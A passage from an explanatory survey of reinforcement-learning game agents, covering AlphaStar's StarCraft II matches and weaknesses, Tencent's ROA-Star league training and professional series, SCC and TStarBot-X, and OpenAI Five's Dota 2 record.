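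AlphaStar's ten wins are weak evidence about its strategy, because an agent with its speed, accuracy and view of the map can win battles with an army that ought to lose them. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. It averaged 277 actions a minute, against MaNa's 390. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* shows that these averages are misleading by looking at the fastest five-second stretches. Professionals often reach their highest speeds outside battle, by repeating simple commands, and usually peak at 200 to 350 actions a minute while fighting. AlphaStar's bursts came during battles, and in each of its five wins over MaNa it peaked at nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. AlphaStar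 could also see everything its units saw at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map.

### How MaNa won the live game

DeepMind also trained a prototype that had to move a camera, as a person does. On an internal leaderboard, where agents play one another, it was almost as strong as the version without a camera. MaNa beat it in a live game on 24 January 2019.

AlphaStar had the better start and built an army consisting mostly of Stalkers. MaNa then loaded ground troops into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar marched its army home. MaNa picked up his troops before the Stalkers could trap them, flew out of reach, and came back when the army set out again.

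A strong human player would probably have left a few Stalkers at home or built a Phoenix, a fighter aircraft that could have shot down the transport. AlphaStar chased the transport with Oracles, which can only attack ground targets, and kept recalling its army. Synced reports that the commentator Artosis noticed this during the game and said MaNa could gain an advantage if he kept luring AlphaStar back. MaNa had also placed an Observer, an invisible flying scout, in AlphaStar's base. As Liu points out, it showed him nearly everything AlphaStar was doing, and AlphaStar never dealt with it. MaNa used the time he gained to build an army with many Immortals, armoured walkers that do well against Stalkers, and destroyed AlphaStar's army and then its base.

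AlphaStar responded to MaNa's raids by going home to defend, which is sound against a single raid. Its mistake was to respond the same way every time, although its memory could have recorded that the raids kept coming. MaNa noticed the pattern within minutes and built his plan around it.

AI Impacts considers three explanations for the loss. First, the camera may have made the game harder for the agent, which now had to remember what was happening elsewhere on the map and seemed less willing to split its forces. Second, the agent may have trained too little. It had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents had lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa. Third, AlphaStar's agents in general may have had flaws that a skilled person could find within a few games. AI Impacts thought the first two explanations were more important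 but could not rule out the third, and one game is too little evidence to distinguish between them.

### The test on Battle.net

For the public test, DeepMind kept AlphaStar's camera view, limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds (not counting duplicates) and trained it to play all three races. DeepMind tested three frozen versions of each race's agent: one trained only by imitation, one after 27 days of league training and one after the full 44 days. Battle.net matched them with players of similar rating who had agreed to take part, as most players had. AlphaStar had no information about who its opponents were, and its account name did not reveal that it was a program.

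The games took place on four maps. Blizzard had changed its selection of seven maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the four that remained instead of retraining AlphaStar for the new ones. The results therefore don't show how AlphaStar would have performed on unfamiliar maps.

The final agents played 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues give the records and ratings below, and Liu lists the league of each opponent. Grandmaster league contains the top 200 players in a region, and Master is the next league down.

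| Race | Games won | Rating | Ranked players rated lower | Won against Grandmasters | Won against Masters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 11 of 14 | 14 of 15 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 5 of 15 | 13 of 14 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 7 of 13 | 11 of 16 |

AlphaStar lost the other three games, which were against unranked accounts. In one of the 25 Protoss wins, the opponent quit after one second. Thirty games is also a small sample, so a record of 18 wins is compatible with a true win rate between about 42% and 75%.

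All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, and together they put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, though some players were still stronger. The rating formula converts the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. For example, a player with a 300-point lead should win about 70% of games. To check their calculations, Vinyals and colleagues applied the formula to TLO's latest 200 games and got a rating of 6,334, almost exactly his official one. Against an opponent with that rating, the formula would give AlphaStar's Protoss agent about a 46% chance of winning, its Terran agent 31% and its Zerg agent 19%.

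Vinyals and colleagues designed the test to estimate AlphaStar's strength against opponents who did not adjust to it, so they say it did not directly measure how well players could exploit it over repeated games. Battle.net chose the opponents, and DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts, so few people could have met the same agent often enough to test and refine a strategy against it.

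Some players recognised AlphaStar anyway. It did not use control groups, the keyboard shortcuts for selecting a saved set of units, and AI Impacts knew of no strong human player who did without them. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat an odd opponent and realised from the replay that he had probably been playing AlphaStar. DeepMind halted the test of the midpoint agents while their ratings were still rising, because their anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. Stopping was reasonable if the aim was to measure ordinary strength, since a rating means less when opponents treat one player differently from the others. But players who knew they were facing AlphaStar could have looked for a counter-strategy, and the test excluded such players as far as it could.

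### Cannon rushes and other losses

DeepMind released the replays, and Liu wrote a short description of each of the 90 games that the final agents played. The descriptions are one person's interpretation, and some are only a sentence long, but they give a good idea of what beat AlphaStar.

One strategy that stands out is the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player sends a worker across the map in the first minutes to hide a Pylon near the enemy base and build Photon Cannons beside it. Photon Cannons are buildings that shoot, and they work only near a Pylon, which powers them. Protected by the first cannons, the worker adds more Pylons and cannons, each a little further forward, until the cannons can hit the enemy's workers and buildings. Cannons can't move and do nothing until they are finished, so a defender who sees the first Pylon in time can send workers to destroy it, but one who finds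 it a minute later may already have lost.

AlphaStar played 36 games against Protoss opponents. According to Liu's descriptions, the opponent built cannons at or beside one of AlphaStar's bases in nine of them. AlphaStar lost seven of those nine games, including at least one with each of its three agents, and only six of the other 27. The difference is large, although the sample is small and people who choose this attack may be unusually practised at it. The cannons also did not decide every game by themselves. The Terran agent, for instance, held off the first attack but could not expand for a long time afterwards and fell behind.

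AlphaStar lost one game to a small variation on the cannon rush. It had learned the standard defence, which is to attack with its workers. Liu describes a player who put two Pylons in a narrow space and a cannon between them. AlphaStar's workers split up among the three targets and failed to destroy the cannon before it was finished. DeepMind's held-out strategies had included a cannon rush, but learning to stop one version evidently did not guarantee a good response to another.

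AlphaStar also scouted little, which matters most against attacks that depend on secrecy. Liu records scouting in 15 of the Protoss agent's 30 games, but in none of its 14 games against other Protoss players, the only opponents who can build cannons. The Terran agent scouted in five games, all against other Terrans, searching the area around its own base for hidden barracks. The Zerg agent never scouted with a worker, relying instead on Overlords, flying units that are much slower than workers. It lost one game to a few early soldiers and workers who built armed structures inside its base.

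Liu suggests that training may have taught the agents to keep their workers at home, because a worker sent to scout gathers no resources. If so, a high average win rate allowed this weakness to persist, since scouting helps only in the few games in which the opponent is hiding something.

Several other defeats followed a similar course, with AlphaStar repeating something that had stopped working:

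- A Terran player who was close to losing built Battlecruisers, large warships that can teleport across the map, and used them to kill workers. AlphaStar's Zerg agent found no answer and eventually flew its unarmed Overlords straight at them.
- A Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which attack from underground and stay invisible unless the enemy has a detector. The Protoss agent advanced and retreated for minutes. It had owned a detector earlier in the game, so it was able to build one, but it did not replace the one it had lost.
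- The Terran agent spent several minutes trying to put buildings on ground where the rules did not allow them.

In two more of the Zerg agent's losses, the opponent used a Warp Prism and a couple of powerful units to keep AlphaStar's army occupied for a long time. Liu compares one of these games to what MaNa had done. The Zerg agent had trained for 44 days, so the prototype's short training can't fully explain this weakness. The camera might still be part of the explanation, since both agents had one.

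### Did AlphaStar out-think its opponents?

Critics accept that AlphaStar was strong but deny that its strength was strategic. The blogger orthonormal (2019), in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, argues that it had a few solid plans for each race, executed them with superb unit control, and rarely seemed to respond to what the opponent was planning. In this account, AlphaStar never reasoned about how an opponent could respond to its actions. Instead, training replaced agents that lost to opponents who exploited their mistakes, so the finished agent had no decent response to strategies from outside the league.

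Liu's replays support much of this description. In every game where its opening was visible, the Protoss agent began by raiding the enemy's workers with Adepts, which are light soldiers, and then with Oracles. The Zerg agent followed one plan in 28 of 30 games. Liu also argues that AlphaStar still had an advantage in battle despite the limits on its actions. About half of people's actions move the camera, compared with about a third of the Protoss agent's. Excluding camera movements, the Protoss agent made 58% more effective actions per minute than its opponents.

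The results give less support to one of orthonormal's more specific claims, that AlphaStar's Protoss and Terran agents were weaker against human Zergs than against other races. The argument is that these agents never practised against a patient Zerg player, because AlphaStar's own Zerg agents nearly always attacked early. But the two agents won 20 of their 27 games against Zerg players and 23 of 33 against everyone else, and the Protoss agent's rating was slightly higher against Zergs than against Protoss players. There are too few games to rule out a weakness, but they show no sign of a large one.

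AlphaStar's defenders can point out that it earned its Grandmaster rating under limits on its speed. On average, it took effective actions slightly faster than its human opponents, but its peak rates were far below theirs. TLO, who had joined the project by then and is one of the paper's authors, said the new version felt "very fair" and not superhuman in its control. In November 2019, AlphaStar also won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. It would be hard to achieve these results with good unit control but poor decisions about what to build and when to fight.

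Professional players also rehearse. They work out most new strategies between matches and drill them in dozens of practice games. During a match they have little time to think, and they mostly use responses they prepared earlier. If playing from memory means that AlphaStar is not a strategist, the same is true of professionals in much of their play.

But professionals also vary what they have rehearsed. Liu gives the example of a player called Classic, who used a different tactic in each of the six games of a major final. AlphaStar did not need to do this on Battle.net, because almost every opponent was facing it for the first time. Its predictable play would have been a weakness against an opponent who knew what to expect. Its repetitiveness on Battle.net may reflect how DeepMind trained and tested it as much as any inability to play differently.

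The replays show that AlphaStar sometimes changed its play when it learned something about its opponent, but they can't show whether it reasoned. In one game, the Terran agent found barracks hidden near its base, immediately built a defensive bunker, and won. In another, the Protoss agent's scout found that a Zerg opponent had not built a second base, a common sign of an early attack, and saw three workers leaving home. AlphaStar did not change its play and lost to the attack. An agent that had learned particular responses to particular sights would behave this way, reacting well to some warnings and ignoring others that a person would find just as obvious.

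These games show that AlphaStar could beat most strong players who hadn't prepared for it, and that some uncommon plans beat it more often than ordinary play did. We don't know how often one person could have won by repeating the same plan, because nobody repeatedly tried one, such as a cannon rush, against the finished Zerg agent. Professionals later played repeated games against another agent, ROA-Star.

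## ROA-Star and later StarCraft II leagues

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent presented ROA-Star, a StarCraft II agent, as an improvement on AlphaStar. To compare the two methods, they built their own copy of AlphaStar's league and ran it for ten days with only Protoss players on a single map. They report that the copy's exploiters lost their ability to find weaknesses in the main agent as training went on, and that the main agent's memory did not visibly separate one opponent's strategy from another's.

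The researchers played the league's frozen agents against one another and found that exploiters from later in training did worse against the main agents than earlier ones had. They suggest that a main agent eventually becomes so strong that an exploiter has little chance of finding a winning plan by searching freely.

To examine the memory, they had the copy play 150 games against each of four opponents with fixed strategies, and recorded the numbers stored in its LSTM at several points in each game. They then plotted each set as a dot on a two-dimensional map that places similar sets close together. The dots for the four opponents were mixed together.

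Neither finding necessarily applies to the AlphaStar that played on Battle.net. The copy's main agent trained for about 9.5 billion steps in ten days, 5% as many as AlphaStar's. A main exploiter in the Tencent league had at most 400 million steps for each attempt, compared with 4 billion in DeepMind's. Han and colleagues had earlier trained a small copy of AlphaStar whose exploiters couldn't catch up, and they attributed this to similarly short attempts. However, they also read DeepMind's published results as showing that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up late in training, so short attempts are probably not the whole explanation.

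The map of the memory is weaker evidence. An LSTM also stores information about the agent's own base and army, which may have determined where the dots fell. The stored numbers could have contained information about the opponent's strategy without the map showing it. Training a simple program to identify the opponent from those numbers would have been a more direct test.

### Exploiters that follow a chosen plan

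AlphaStar's exploiters could try any strategy and earned reward only for winning. Most exploiters in ROA-Star's league also earn reward for carrying out a given strategy. They receive it as a statistic z, the summary of a human player's build order and units that AlphaStar's main agents used. Huang and colleagues call them goal-conditioned exploiters. This narrows the search, because each exploiter starts with a build to follow and mainly has to learn how to win with it.

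The plans come from a fixed list of 193. To make the list, the researchers took plans from 120,938 replays of Protoss against Protoss, grouped them by how similar their build orders were, and drew equally from every group so that common openings would not crowd out rare ones. The main agent practises the same plans. For each plan, the training system keeps running averages of the main agent's win rate when it is supposed to follow the plan and of the edit distance between the plan and what the agent builds. Both are needed, since a plan can have a low win rate simply because the agent cannot yet carry it out.

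In 30% of resets, the exploiter becomes an "exploitative exploiter" (the paper's term). It starts as a copy of the current main agent, receives one of the tenth of plans with the highest win rates, and plays only that plan until its next reset. Because it already has the main agent's skill, it can use all its training to refine that plan, including its fine control of units, and may find fights that the main agent handles badly.

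In half of resets, the exploiter becomes a neglected-plan exploiter ("explorative exploiter" in the paper). It starts from the imitation network and receives one of the 15% of plans that the main agent carries out least faithfully. If the main agent never plays a strategy properly, it won't face that strategy in self-play, so these plans are a sensible place to look for strategic weaknesses. In the remaining 20% of resets, the exploiter has no plan and works as AlphaStar's did.

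Neglected plans are hard to learn, partly because a reward based on edit distance can stay high when an agent leaves out a plan's key items. One plan on the list has 20 items. The eleventh is a Dark Shrine, the building that unlocks Dark Templars, and two Dark Templars come later. An agent that builds everything except these three items has an edit distance of only 3, so it collects most of the reward without building the Dark Templars the plan is meant to produce. ROA-Star's neglected-plan exploiters instead earn reward for each correct item up to the first mistake, so an agent that skips the Dark Shrine earns reward for only the first ten items.

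The researchers also added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single missing item m, it is

L = −log π(m | o, a, z),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to building m, o and a are what the agent has observed and done so far, and z is its plan. If the policy builds the missing Dark Shrine with a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the exploiter directly towards the missing building and does not have to wait until it tries one by chance. The term applies only when the agent is choosing something to produce, so it doesn't interfere with learning to fight.

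Huang and colleagues tested this on six neglected plans. They measured how often an exploiter built the last item correctly after building all the earlier ones correctly. After 400 million steps, exploiters with AlphaStar's reward scored 0 on all six plans, while those with the new reward and loss scored between 50% and 80%. Over the first ten days of league training, ROA-Star's exploiters also used a wider range of strategies than the copy's. These included proxy openings, in which a player hides important buildings outside their base, often close to the enemy.

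Even so, the exploiters seldom dominated the main agent. The system freezes and resets a main exploiter when it wins 70% of its games against the main agent or reaches 400 million steps. The main agent trained for 44.2 billion steps over 50 days. At the same pace, the main exploiter had time for about 110 full-length attempts, and it produced 113 frozen copies. Almost every attempt must therefore have reached the step limit, after about ten hours, without winning 70% of its games. The main agent may have had few large weaknesses, or ten hours may have been too short to find them.

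All 193 plans also come from human games, so they don't help an exploiter find build orders that people never use. TStarBot-X's specialised starting points have the same limitation. An exploiter following a plan can still choose when and where to attack, so it may discover new tactics.

### Predicting what the opponent is hiding

AlphaStar received no direct training in recognising strategies and could learn to do so only from winning and losing. ROA-Star adds opponent modelling through a separate network that learns to predict what the opponent has.

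This network learns from replays of human games, which record the opponent's true state. Its encoder compresses what one player has seen of the opponent so far into a short list of numbers, h. Its decoder uses h to predict what the player cannot see: how many units and buildings of each type the opponent has, which technologies are under research, and whether important buildings stand outside the opponent's base. Each prediction is a choice from a fixed set of options, such as 0, 1, 2 or more than 2 for the number of Stargates.

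The network trains to reduce the loss

L = −E[log p(y | h)] + β · KL(q(h | o) ‖ N(0, 1)).

Here y stands for the true answers, o for what the player has seen of the opponent, q for the encoder and p for the decoder. The encoder produces a range of likely values for h, and E is the average over that range. The first term is large when the decoder gives the true answers a low probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and a standard bell curve. It discourages the encoder from storing details that do not improve the predictions, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

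The researchers replaced the first term with a version called focal loss, which gives less weight to easy questions. Most kinds of building are absent most of the time, so without this change, a network could score well by nearly always answering "none". On 3,000 human replays used only for testing, the network's average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for technologies under research and 0.75 for buildings outside the base.

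After this training, the researchers freeze the encoder, and every agent in the league receives h along with its other observations. But predictions need evidence, and AlphaStar rarely sent scouts to collect any. ROA-Star therefore also earns a reward for scouting. During training, the system knows the opponent's true strategy and can measure how wrong the predictions are at time t:

H(t) = −Σ yᵢ log Pᵢ(t),

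where yᵢ is 1 for each true answer and 0 for the others, and Pᵢ(t) is the probability that the network gives to that answer. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0),

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the predictions are most accurate.

Suppose the opponent has a hidden Dark Shrine, and the network gives it a probability of 10%. This prediction adds −log 0.1 = 2.3 to H. If a scout then sees the building and the probability rises to 90%, the prediction adds only 0.1, and the agent gets a reward of 2.2. The agent gets almost no reward when a scout finds only what the network already expected, so the reward favours scouting that improves the network's predictions. The agent isn't penalized when H rises, because an opponent's strategy normally gets harder to predict as the game goes on.

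The reward had the intended effect. The researchers ran 2,000 games between two agents that had each trained for five days, one with opponent modelling and one without. The agent with opponent modelling discovered new enemy buildings much sooner. They then tested both agents against four opponents, each trained to play one fixed strategy.

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without opponent modelling | Win rate with it |
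|---|---|---|
| Blink Stalkers, which can teleport short distances | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors | 48% | 58% |
| Void Rays, a type of warship | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templars from a Dark Shrine outside the base | 50% | 56% |

The biggest gain came against the strategy that had caused the most trouble. Both agents tended to build a Stargate, which produces aircraft, and then a Robotics Facility, but the agent with opponent modelling departed from this order more often, even in its first choice of technology. Against Blink Stalkers, it more often opened with the Robotics Facility, which can produce Immortals. Against Dark Templars, it built more Forges and more Photon Cannons, which can detect invisible units. These changes are better evidence of adaptation within a game than a higher win rate alone, because an agent can also win more often by playing the same plan better.

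The gains against the other three strategies are less certain, because it would take more than 500 games on each side to clearly distinguish a six-point difference from chance. Even with opponent modelling, this five-day agent lost between 40% and 48% of its games against opponents that each had only one plan.

The prediction network is also likely to mispredict some strategies, because it was trained on human games and its weights stay fixed throughout league training. When an opponent does something that people never do, the network may match it to a human strategy and make the wrong prediction. Huang and colleagues suggest studying how much the variety of strategies in the human data matters.

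The network's predictions also concern what the opponent owns and where. An agent could predict every building in an opponent's base and still respond badly to repeated raids like MaNa's.

### ROA-Star against the copy of AlphaStar

Huang and colleagues compared the complete method with their copy of AlphaStar after ten days of training on the same hardware. Each main agent played 100 games against every frozen agent from both leagues, including the exploiters.

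| After ten days | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's worst-case win rate | 1% | 44% |
| League's relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

ROA-Star's main agent and the copy differ much more in their worst matchups than in their average results. The copy won about 70% of its games overall, but at least one opponent beat it in 99 of 100 games. No opponent in the test beat ROA-Star's main agent that often. ROA-Star's exploiters also contribute to its league score.

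A shorter experiment suggests that both additions mattered. After five days, the copy's worst-case win rate against other main agents was 6%. Opponent modelling alone raised it to 19%, the new exploiters alone to 21%, and both together to 50%. Exploiters with randomly chosen plans raised it to only 12%, so the choice of plans seems to have helped too. The two additions together achieved more than the sum of their separate gains, which makes sense because a worst-case rate is limited by the most damaging remaining weakness.

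The ten-day test was harder for the copy than for ROA-Star. Each main agent had already trained against its own league's exploiters, so only the other league's exploiters were unfamiliar. The copy faced ROA-Star's varied exploiters, while ROA-Star faced exploiters that the researchers had already found to be weak. The 44% therefore doesn't show how ROA-Star would do against unfamiliar exploiters as capable as its own. The researchers did not report training a new exploiter against the frozen main agent, which would have been a stricter test.

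The result also does not measure the performance of DeepMind's finished AlphaStar, which trained for far longer and against all three races. The researchers trained and tested ROA-Star only in Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map, Kairos Junction.

### Twenty games each against three professionals

Huang and colleagues invited professionals to study their agent and look for its weaknesses, whereas DeepMind had tried to keep people from recognising AlphaStar on Battle.net. Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, who ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss professionals, each played 20 games against the version that had trained for 50 days. They played ten games in one session and ten more a week later, with three minutes between games and a longer break after five. They could watch replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different approaches.

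The agent played with frozen weights and had no way to adapt between games, so only the players could use what they had learned in earlier games. MacSed and Jieshi chose to receive 150 yuan for each win and 50 for each loss. Cyan chose a flat 100 yuan per game, so had no financial reason to win.

ROA-Star drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. It won 32 of the 60 games, or 53%, which is compatible with a true win rate between about 41% and 65%. These scores suggest it was roughly level with the professionals it played, although Huang and colleagues call it superhuman.

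The totals also don't show how the results changed during each series. The researchers plotted the agent's win rate over time and report that the agent led at first but lost ground as the players learned more about it. The plotted rate is cumulative, ending at the total for all 20 games, so early wins still raise the later points. The win rate in the later games alone must have been lower than the plotted rate.

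The published scores give a range for how much lower. ROA-Star won a best-of-five match against each player. If these matches were the opening games, as the early lead implies, it won three to five of the first five games against each player. Subtracting those from its total wins gives the range for the remaining games.

| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins in all 20 games | In the first 5 | In the last 15 |
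|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 |
| Cyan | 12 | 3 to 5 | 7 to 9 |
| MacSed | 10 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 |
| Total | 32 of 60 | 9 to 15 of 15 | 17 to 23 of 45 |

After the first five games, ROA-Star won between 38% and 51% of the time, down from at least 60% before. Jieshi and MacSed each won between eight and ten of their last 15 games.

Huang and colleagues argue that because the agent's final win rate was never below 50%, the players had not found a strategy that could beat it continuously. The final win rate can't establish that, because a player who lost the first ten games and then won ten in a row with a single plan would also finish at 50%. But no player won more than ten of the last 15 games, so nobody found a reliable win within the first few games and kept using it.

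The results also don't show that anyone found a reliable way to win later. Evenly matched players often split 15 games eight to seven, and a player with an even chance in every game wins ten or more about 15% of the time. Players who are experimenting may also lose games they would have won by repeating their best plan. Settling the question would require knowing which plan each player used in each game, and the researchers don't provide this.

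ROA-Star's developers released a video in which the agent scouts a professional's cannon rush and stops it, shown next to one of AlphaStar's losses to the same attack. The video shows that ROA-Star could defend against a strategy that had beaten AlphaStar on Battle.net, but one selected game is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

Finally, herO, who ranked second in the world among Protoss players, played two best-of-three matches against ROA-Star, with a $100 prize for each match. ROA-Star won the first 2–0 and herO won the second 2–1. The agent won three of the five games, a good result against such a strong player, but five games are too few to tell whether herO had learned how to beat it.

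Speed may account for some of ROA-Star's success. The researchers made it wait at least 130 milliseconds between decisions, and it averaged fewer than 240 actions a minute, which is not unusual for a professional. But its peak was somewhere below 800 actions a minute, and if it came near that rate in battle, it had the same kind of advantage in unit control as the early AlphaStar.

### SCC, TStarBot-X and work since ROA-Star

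Two earlier projects had already tried to train exploiters more efficiently. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) describe StarCraft Commander, a Terran agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. They started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a chosen z, a technique they call agent branching. ROA-Star's best-plan exploiters work in much the same way.

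Wang and colleagues give the example of the reaper rush, an early attack with light soldiers that can jump up and down cliffs. Exploiters rewarded only for winning found it very hard to discover this attack and carry it out well. Once a z guided them towards it, they became much better at it, and the main agent learned a defence that also worked against people. This example shows unusually clearly what a goal-conditioned exploiter can add, though the rush had to be in the human data already.

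They also tested SCC outside the conditions of its reinforcement learning, which had used only Terran-against-Terran games on one map. On each of three maps and against each of the three races, it won at least 96 of 100 games, including against a built-in program that sees the whole map and gathers extra resources. The imitation network had beaten that program in only 8% to 38% of games. SCC's skill carried over to other races and maps. But the imitation stage had already included games against every race and on one of the two new maps, and a built-in program does not search for an opponent's weaknesses.

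At various stages of training, SCC played five games each against four ranked players and won 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 and 5–0. The researchers asked players to use surprise attacks in some of these games and report that SCC responded well, but give no separate score for them. In June 2020 the finished system beat two professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. SCC had three main agents, and the researchers picked one at random for each game in the five-game series, which made it harder for a player to prepare for the next game. SCC also had no fixed limit on its speed and averaged about 400 actions a minute by the end of training.

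TStarBot-X, the Tencent agent that played only Zerg, relied more on human knowledge. Han and colleagues gave exploiters specialised starting points and also let some of them continue from earlier exploiters that had won between 20% and 50% of games against the main agent. These earlier exploiters did not yet win most of their games but were close enough to be worth improving, and continuing from them avoided training again from the imitation network. On the last day of training, a few of the newest exploiters still beat the main agent more than half the time, so the league was evidently still producing counter-strategies.

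Han and colleagues also wrote several rules for the main agent and penalized it during training for breaking them. For example, it was supposed to produce Overseers, which can detect invisible units, after seeing Lurkers, and to prepare defences against aircraft after seeing any. The finished agent changed its army to suit its opponent. It made more Overseers when facing Lurkers, and many Hydralisks, which can shoot upwards, when facing flying Mutalisks. These reactions are useful within a game, but the researchers had specified some of them in advance, and the opponents in this test came from the agent's own league.

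TStarBot-X won 35 games and lost one against four human players. Two of the four were Master players who normally played other races. The Grandmaster who beat it said the agent was poor at multitasking and at dealing with opponents who multitasked. This weakness resembles AlphaStar's difficulty with raids that drew its army back and forth.

| Agent | Match-up | Games won and lost against people | Longest series against one person |
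|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | Zerg against Zerg | 35–1 | 13 games |
| SCC | Terran against Terran | 21–3 | 5 games |
| ROA-Star | Protoss against Protoss | 35–30 | 20 games |

ROA-Star has the worst record of the three, but it is the only one that played long series against professionals who were studying it. If its designers had stopped after five games with each of the first three players, they would have reported three match wins and no losses. SCC's series against professionals were too short to show whether it would have lost its advantage in the same way.

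SenseTime (2022) announced that its agent DI-star was on par with top professionals after five weeks of training and 100 million games, but the company gave no scores.

No new league for the full game seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Surveys such as *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and *Learning to Play* (2026) still use AlphaStar as their StarCraft II example. Some research on the full game now uses agents based on language models. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), for example, includes a way to test these agents against one another.

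*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether an agent can reach the top level of a smaller strategy game by training only against its current self, with no exploiters or past opponents. Success would show that strong play in that game doesn't require a league, though the agent might still be easy to exploit.

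## OpenAI Five and Honor of Kings: new opponents, heroes and rules

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. It had trained without a league or exploiters, playing only against current and past versions of itself. Five days after the win, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against it. It won 99.4% of the games, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

Dota 2 is a team battle game, or multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along the lanes towards the enemy, and towers defend each side. Heroes collect gold, partly by killing creeps, and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base.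 Dota 2 has a fog of war, as StarCraft does. A game takes about 45 minutes.

### Training against its own past

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single network with about 159 million weights. Five copies played together, each with its own hero and LSTM memory. The network trained without human games and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months.

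In 80% of training games, the newest version played against itself. In the other 20% it played a past version, to stop it from forgetting how to beat older strategies. The system gave each past version i a score qᵢ and chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current agent beat that version, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions and η was 0.01. If the current agent lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the system picks each version, so on average a score falls in proportion to the agent's win rate against that version. Versions that the agent beats easily therefore drop out of use, much as they do in AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play. The difference is that no learner in OpenAI's system had the job of finding weaknesses.

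OpenAI relied on random conditions for some of the variety that AlphaStar got from human replays and exploiters. The system chose random heroes for each training game and varied their starting strength, the items they bought and the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team. Early agents always lost to Roshan and would have learned to avoid it. When its health was close to zero, they could kill it by chance and learn that attacking it was worthwhile.

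The designers also restricted the game. Five and its opponents could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use certain items that give a player temporary control of several units. Hand-written rules, which training could not change, determined Five's purchases and controlled the courier that delivers items to heroes.

### From defeats in 2018 to the win over OG

Berner and colleagues list Five's matches against strong human teams.

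| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators, most of them with professional experience | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

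OpenAI (2018) reported that the first of the five defeats came after the audience had picked Five's heroes to make it lose. Five trained with random groups of heroes, and this group may have been a bad combination, so the defeat doesn't show that Five failed to cope with an unfamiliar line-up.

The other four defeats are more informative about Five's strategy. At this stage Five sought large fights early in the game. Berner and colleagues describe this style as risky, because it brought quick wins when it worked but left Five no way to recover when it didn't. Consistent with this, all of Five's wins up to August 2018 took less than 32 minutes, and all five defeats took more than 35. Team Secret lost its first game in 17 minutes and then won two long ones.

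Five had developed this style under a special rule that gave each hero its own courier, which enemies could not kill, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). The couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking instead of going home to recover. OpenAI switched to the normal rule, one vulnerable courier per team, six days before the August matches against paiN Gaming and the Chinese team. OpenAI thought Five needed more training and did not blame the change for the two defeats. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both human teams also trapped Five's heroes in situations they had not learned to escape.

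Five won every listed game from October onwards, including two against Team Lithium that lasted 48 minutes. By the end, it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training computation, and reports that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the August version. That win rate somewhat overstates the newer version's advantage, because the two played under rules that only the newer one had trained on.

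Five could also react within a game. To study its memory, the researchers trained small additional networks to predict from the memory's contents whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, two of Five's heroes attacked a tower, and the predictions for both rose. When human-controlled heroes came to defend the tower, Five's heroes retreated and the predictions fell to zero. This is good evidence that Five changed its immediate plans when it saw enemies coming, but not that it could recognise an opponent's overall strategy.

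Five had some advantages in speed and vision. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test, and it received all the visible information at once, as the early AlphaStar did. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a stricter test, in which xAI's Grok 5 would watch a monitor through a camera and play League of Legends, a similar game, against the champions T1. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported in April 2026 that the match had no confirmed date, and it does not appear to have taken place since.

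### Three days against the public

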